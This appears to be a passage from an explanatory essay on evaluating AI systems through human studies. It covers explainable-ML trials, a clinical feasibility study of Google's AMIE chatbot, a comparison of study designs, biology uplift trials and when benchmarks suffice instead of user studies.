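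Another team that included Carnegie Mellon researchers tested explanations on professionals who review online purchases for fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, found no evidence that the explanations improved the reviewers' decisions. An earlier, less realistic experiment on the same kind of work had led to different conclusions.

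In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon also proposed a way to avoid user studies that are likely to fail. They first define the decision that an explanation should support, then train a program to make it using only the information a participant would see. If the program cannot learn to make the decision, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information and is not worth testing on people. If the program succeeds, the explanation still needs a user study because people might not use the information, just as Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to use a correct suggestion.

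Some newer trials have found that explanations help. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested factory workers who inspected products and radiologists who read chest X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI highlighted the suspicious part of the image than when it gave only a score. One plausible reason is that an expert can check a highlighted spot at a glance, which is much easier than checking a list of factors that influenced a fraud score. Whether explanations help probably depends on the task and the type of explanation, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that they will help in another.

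### Recruiting real patients

Medical studies often use scenarios, partly because real patients are hard to recruit and need protection. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a study with real patients takes. Between April and November 2025, patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their doctors received the conversation and a summary.

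The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study. The number of participants shrank at every step:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

The 1,452 include patients who were not eligible, so most did not refuse. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose primary language was not English. Participants also had to use a computer rather than a phone. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients, which matters because supervisors noticed that older people often needed more time. Recruitment was so slow that the team raised the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through.

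A doctor watched every conversation live by video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. The team began with ten patients and then paused to review the procedure's safety. No conversation had to be stopped, though one supervising doctor corrected AMIE when it said that a past operation was still to come. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

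AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. But the patients' doctors could see that list before the appointment, and in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it.

Patients' attitudes towards AI also improved after the chat. They filled in the attitude questionnaire after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors, so the doctor may have caused some of the improvement.

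The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues wanted to learn whether such a study was safe and practical, and a single group was enough for that. One useful practical finding was that doctors had not had a chance to read the material before the appointment in 27% of the cases for which they returned a questionnaire. A laboratory study would have missed this problem because the doctors would have been given the material to read.

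### Choosing a study design

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its letter tool reduces missed follow-up appointments. If the rate falls from 10% to 8% after the launch, the cause may be the tool or text-message reminders that started in the same month. Randomly choosing which patients receive the tool's summaries would separate the tool's effect from that of the reminders, because both groups would get the reminders.

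When random assignment is not possible, a comparison group can make a before-and-after study much more convincing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes at companies that had adopted the tools with changes at those that had not yet adopted them. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. A trial that timed individual programmers would probably not have shown this.

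The table compares four designs. The first two differ mainly in how realistic the work is, because a laboratory task can also use random assignment, as Bean and colleagues did.

| Design | What it can establish | How long it takes | Whether the model is outdated by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | Whether people do a set task better with one system than with another, but not whether they would in daily life | Hours per person, and about two months of data collection for Bean and colleagues | Often; Bean and colleagues' paper appeared 16 months after data collection ended |
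| Randomised trial in real work | Whether the system caused a change for the people and tasks in the trial | Months | Often; METR published within weeks, but started a new trial with newer tools a month later |
| Live A/B test | Whether a change to a product affects something the company records, such as clicks or complaints | Often days or weeks | Usually not when the company makes its decision, but many results are never published |
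| Before-and-after study | Whether results changed after adoption and, with a good comparison group, whether adoption was the likely cause | Months or years | The results usually mix several generations of models |

An A/B test is the fastest way to get evidence from real use, but only an organisation with a deployed product can run one. It also measures only what the organisation records, so it may miss errors that don't lead to a click, such as a patient misreading a dose.

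### Results that arrive too late

The Center for Global Development warns that a randomised trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the model it tested may no longer be available. After 50 conversations in their study, Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become too slow.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while carrying out basic procedures over eight weeks. The models seemed to help with some individual steps but did not significantly increase the share of people who completed all the core tasks. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts,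 because models were already beating specialists on biology benchmarks.

METR (2026) published an account by Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during that time. Righetti says that skilled staff were harder to find than money, and notes that one major biology benchmark cost more than the trial, at $2.9 million.

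Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still reflect what people can do. Companies could rely on benchmarks between trials, as long as they can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Researchers could run smaller trials more often. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests having engineers do the same 50 tasks with each new model, for roughly $10,000 per round. Each round would need different engineers, since anyone who had already done the tasks would be faster. The trials would save money by not paying people to do the tasks without AI, so the results would depend on estimates of how long the tasks take without it.

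Some findings from these trials remain useful after the tested model is replaced. The biology trial measured how well novices do with only the internet, which later trials can use as a baseline if their participants and tasks are similar. Bean and colleagues' transcripts show that people omit important symptoms, and a new model will not change that unless it prompts people for them. Clear reporting also makes old trials more useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing and documenting such trials.

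### Research that does not need users

Many researchers could reasonably reply that their work has no users to study. A paper might present a faster way to train a model, a proof that an algorithm converges or a better way to compress images. Its claims are about a component, and a program can measure speed or file size more accurately than a participant can.

A user study can be the wrong way to judge a component. Suppose a new component raises the accuracy of a medical chatbot's suggestions from 90% to 92%, and people follow a third of them. The users' own success rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. If that rate starts at around 43%, as in Bean and colleagues' trial, detecting the change would take roughly 80,000 people in each group. An automatic test could detect the two-point improvement with a few thousand questions and would show its cause more clearly.

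Components also have to work before it makes sense to test them on people. It would be wasteful and unethical to recruit patients to test a system that gives wrong answers even when given all the facts.

This reply applies to claims about the component but not to claims about what it does for people. A paper can report that a model fixes more bugs according to a benchmark's tests without recruiting any programmers. But METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the paper also claims that the model saves programmers work, somebody has to ask or observe them.
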